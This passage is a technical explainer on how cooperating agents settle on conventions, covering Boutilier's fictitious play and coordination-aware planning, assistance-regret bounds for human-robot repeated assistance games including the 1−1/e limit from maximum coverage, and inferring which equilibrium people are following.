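In round 2, each agent goes where the other one was, so they swap sides. The counts are then equal again and both moves tie, so each agent tosses a coin in round 3. If they match, each has a reason to expect the same move again, and they repeat it forever. Otherwise they swap sides once more and toss again in round 5. The probability that they still haven't matched after nine rounds is 1/32, or about 3%. On average, one toss fails, and they miss a point in that round and another in the swap after it, so they lose an average of two points however long they play.

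The coin tosses keep the agents from getting stuck. If A's program always breaks ties by going left and B's by going right, they will alternate between the first two rows of the table forever and earn nothing. Boutilier therefore requires each agent to choose at random whenever several moves are best responses. The probability of coordination then approaches 1 as the rounds continue. Two programs that both broke ties by going left would match at once, but only because their programmers happened to choose the same rule.

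### How agreement can be delayed

Removing the tie can slow coordination. In one of Boutilier's examples, the pair earns 4 points for matching, 1 if A goes left and B goes right, and 0 if they do the opposite. With equal counts, A expects 2.5 from left and 2 from right, while B expects 2.5 from right and 2 from left. Neither has a reason to toss a coin, so they are certain to miss. They miss for five rounds, earning 3 of a possible 20 points. Their counts don't make the two moves tie until round 6, when they can toss a coin. If that fails, they have to wait another seven rounds.

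Unreliable moves cause a different delay if each agent sees only where the other ended up. Suppose A went left in round 1 and saw B on the right. Because B may have aimed left and failed, A adds 0.9 to its count for right and 0.1 to its count for left, bringing them to 1.9 and 1.1. In round 2, A sees B on the left. If A uses Bayes' rule, its earlier expectation that B would go right makes a failed move more likely, so it adds only 0.84 to the count for left and 0.16 to the count for right. The counts are now close, at 1.94 for left and 2.06 for right, but A still has a single best response and doesn't toss a coin.

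Boutilier found that after an initial miss, such a pair can't coordinate until a move fails, so agents with more reliable moves took longer to agree. His version of fictitious play avoids this problem by ignoring what the agent expected. In every round, each agent adds 0.9 to its count for the side where it saw the other agent and 0.1 to its count for the other side, so the counts return to 2 and 2 and the agents can choose at random again. Letting agents choose at random between nearly tied moves also helped a little.

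Even after they agree, these agents have to keep updating their counts, and a run of failed moves can make them disagree again. Boutilier therefore adds a rule that can make an agreement permanent. After each round, both agents work out which optimal joint actions would have made the visible outcome most likely, and they discard the others. If both end up on the left, they discard "both right" for good, even if they had both aimed right and failed. The rule ignores what each agent knows about its own intentions, because agents who used that private knowledge might settle on different conventions and never reconsider them.

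### Planning for a possible miss

Most tasks involve more than one such choice. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* describes multiagent Markov decision processes, in which each agent controls part of every action. A planner can split such a process into a small game for each state, where the payoff of a joint action includes the value of everything that follows. If the agents coordinate in every game, they carry out an optimal policy for the whole task. But the payoffs assume that the agents will coordinate later. An agent that values a future left-right game at 1 may go out of its way to reach it, even though the pair will earn only 0.5 there if they haven't settled on a side.

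*Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) addresses this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. For agents using fictitious play, that would mean adding their counts. The planner then uses an extended form of value iteration, a method that calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This lets agents weigh the short-term and long-term consequences of failing to coordinate, and use the expected value to decide whether to enter or avoid a coordination problem.

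A small example, which isn't Boutilier's, shows how this works. In each round, the two agents can play the left-right game with reliable moves or do a safe job that earns the pair 0.6. If they play, they toss coins until they match and then repeat the matching move. Once they have matched, the game earns 1 a round and they should always play it. Before that, the best choice depends on how many rounds are left:

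- With one round left, playing earns 0.5 on average, so they should do the safe job.
- With two rounds left, two safe jobs earn 1.2. If they play first, they earn 2 half the time. The other half, they earn 0 and then 0.6 from the safe job. The average is 1.3, so they should play.

If a miss also causes a collision with a penalty of 10, the agents should play only if at least 27 rounds remain. A planner that assumed perfect coordination would play in all of these cases. Both agents know whether they have matched before, so they can do the same calculation and reach the same decision.

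### The human leads and the robot follows

The two agents in the left-right game have identical roles, so after a miss they both change sides and miss again. The same thing could happen in the button game. Suppose the human presses left for paperclips, but the robot takes left to mean staples, and the pair earns 0. If both change codes, they will earn 0 again, but if only one changes, they will earn 90 from then on. So they don't need to agree on a code in advance if they agree on who will change.

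If the human keeps her code and the robot sees the reward, trying a code earns 5 less on average in the first round than not trying one, but it lets the pair earn 90 in every later round. Trying a code is therefore better if they play at least twice, since over two rounds it earns 135 on average instead of 100.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assign the roles this way in their algorithms for repeated assistance games. The human is better placed to choose the policy pair because she sees θ. After each round, she can work out what any other combination of actions would have earned, while the robot learns only the reward for the actions they took.

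They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight:

R = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

Rewards run from 0 to 1, and α sets how demanding the comparison is. With α = 1, the comparison is with the full reward the best fixed pair would have earned. In the button game, if we divide rewards by 90, a robot that tries a code in round 1 has an average regret of 0.5 however many rounds follow.

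To find the sources of regret, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider what the pair would have earned if the robot had always played the half that the human planned for it. Adding and subtracting this planned reward gives

R = (α × best fixed pair − planned) + (planned − earned).

The gap between the best fixed pair's reward and the planned reward depends only on how well the human's algorithm plans. The gap between the planned reward and the reward earned is the reward lost to imperfect coordination. The human plays her half exactly as planned, so this loss comes entirely from the robot's choices.

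The robot has to learn only one policy while the plan stays the same, but it has to learn again each time the plan changes. If the human follows p plans over T rounds, a standard learning algorithm has a tracking regret of at most about √(pT), which is its loss compared with a robot that always plays its half of the current plan. The human's algorithm changes plans about √T times, so the loss from miscoordination is at most about √(√T × T) = T^(3/4). A human who changed plans more often could respond faster to new goals, but the robot would spend more time learning new plans.

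The robot's algorithm doesn't need a model of the human or of the reward function. It runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner learns from experience which response yields the most reward. In the button game, this robot would have to learn the meaning of each button separately. A robot that knew the human was using one of the two codes would learn both meanings from one trial.

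### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The 63% guarantee corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e. This limit comes from the difficulty of planning, and it would apply even if a single program controlled both parties.

A robot policy is like a menu with one item for each human action, consisting of that action and the robot's response. The human picks the item that is best for her current θ, so the planner only has to choose the menu. An extra item helps less when the menu is already long, because it matters only if it is better than all the others. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient algorithms reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value for submodular functions like this one.

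For example, suppose the human has two buttons and wants one of six items, all equally likely. The robot can bring a tray with items 1 to 3, a tray with items 4 to 6, or a tray with items 2 to 5. The best menu assigns one button to items 1 to 3 and the other to items 4 to 6, so she always gets what she wants. A planner that starts with the fullest tray, items 2 to 5, can add only one more item with the other button, so she gets what she wants five times out of six.

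With many buttons and trays, this is the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to cover as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any coverage problem into an assistance game, so an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee for assistance games would also solve coverage problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

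This limit doesn't matter in the button game, where the human can check all 36 policy pairs and choose a code that earns 90. If she always uses that code, her plan has no regret even with α = 1, and the robot only has to learn one policy. The pair's average reward then approaches 90, compared with the general guarantee of 57.

### Announcing a new plan

The robot can avoid relearning after each change if the human tells it the new plan. The faster version of the algorithm does this with the shared table of robot policies and a shared random sequence that means "a new plan follows". When her plan changes, the human plays the random sequence and then the code for the robot's new policy.

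With two buttons and 10,000 rounds, the random sequence is 27 presses long. The human's ordinary presses have less than a 0.01% chance of ever producing it by accident. The robot has nine possible policies, so naming one takes another four presses. During the 31 presses of an announcement, the human's actions give no information about what she currently wants, so the pair may earn nothing. But the robot can then play the new policy immediately.

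The regret then grows roughly with √T, and no algorithm can do better than that in general. But the benefit may appear only over very long periods. If the plan changed 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the announcements would take up 3,100 rounds. The table and the random sequence are also conventions that the pair must share beforehand, like the random seed that Treutlein and colleagues reluctantly relied on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the pair could reach the √T rate without these shared conventions.

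### How realistic the assumptions are

The human's algorithm plans using only her past goals and ignores the robot's mistakes, so she keeps her code even when the robot has just misread it. A real person who asks for paperclips and gets staples may well try the other button next time, just as the robot is changing its own interpretation. If both change after every miss, they never match. If each instead changes with probability one half, they miss one more time on average and lose another 90 points.

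People probably can't run the planning algorithm either, but they may not have to, because the robot's algorithm works the same way however the human arrived at her policy. The analysis suggests that the robot could also do well with someone who has a sensible habit and sticks to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't test this with people, so it is unclear how often people behave consistently enough for it to work.

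The robot must also find out how much reward it earned. This is a substantial addition to the office game, where the robot sees only the human's demonstration. A user might supply the information by rating the result or sending back the wrong items. Ratings can help even if some are wrong. Suppose the robot tries a code once and receives a positive rating, and ratings are correct 80% of the time. The robot is then 80% sure of the code, and following it earns 72 a round on average. Following the code earns more on average than making 50 of each item as long as ratings are correct more than 5/9 of the time. If the robot gets no feedback and the human wants both items equally often, the robot can play forever without learning what the buttons mean.

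The guarantee also assumes that the human's goals don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it can fail if an opponent chooses each new goal after seeing how the pair has played. Suppose there are three goals and two buttons, and the pair earns one point whenever the robot identifies the goal. The human and the robot choose their policies separately, so in every round there is a goal that they will communicate successfully at most half the time, and the opponent can pick that goal. A fixed code covering only the two most common goals would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time, so the pair falls behind it by at least 1/6 of a point per round on average, however long they play.

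However, 63% of two thirds is only 0.42, so this example doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee with α = 1 − 1/e. The same argument narrowly rules it out with five goals and four buttons, because 63% of four fifths is 0.506. Ordinary users' goals may also depend on earlier rounds, even though they aren't trying to defeat the robot. For example, someone who has just received 90 staples is more likely to want paperclips next. The guarantee doesn't apply to her, although nothing suggests that she would cause the losses an opponent could.

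### Recognising a convention from behaviour

A robot can sometimes tell which equilibrium people have chosen without seeing any reward. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied a robot moving among several people. Each party had its own costs, and there were several equilibria, such as different ways of passing one another. The robot inferred which equilibrium the others were aiming for and played its own part in it. In simulations, this made its predictions of people's paths more accurate and reduced everyone's costs. The people were simulated too, so they followed one of the equilibria the robot was considering.

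This approach works when the equilibria lead to different behaviour. Suppose a person in a corridor steps left early 80% of the time if she intends to pass on the left, and 30% of the time if she intends to pass on the right. A robot that starts by assigning equal probability to each intention will assign 73% to passing on the left after it detects her early step left.

A single press gives the robot no such clue if the human wants paperclips and staples equally often, because both codes then make each button equally likely. But if both parties know that she wants paperclips 70% of the time, each left press multiplies the odds of "left for paperclips" over the other code by 7/3, and each right press divides them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, seven left presses and three right ones bring the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The robot is then 97% sure of her code, even if it never learns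 whether it made the right item.
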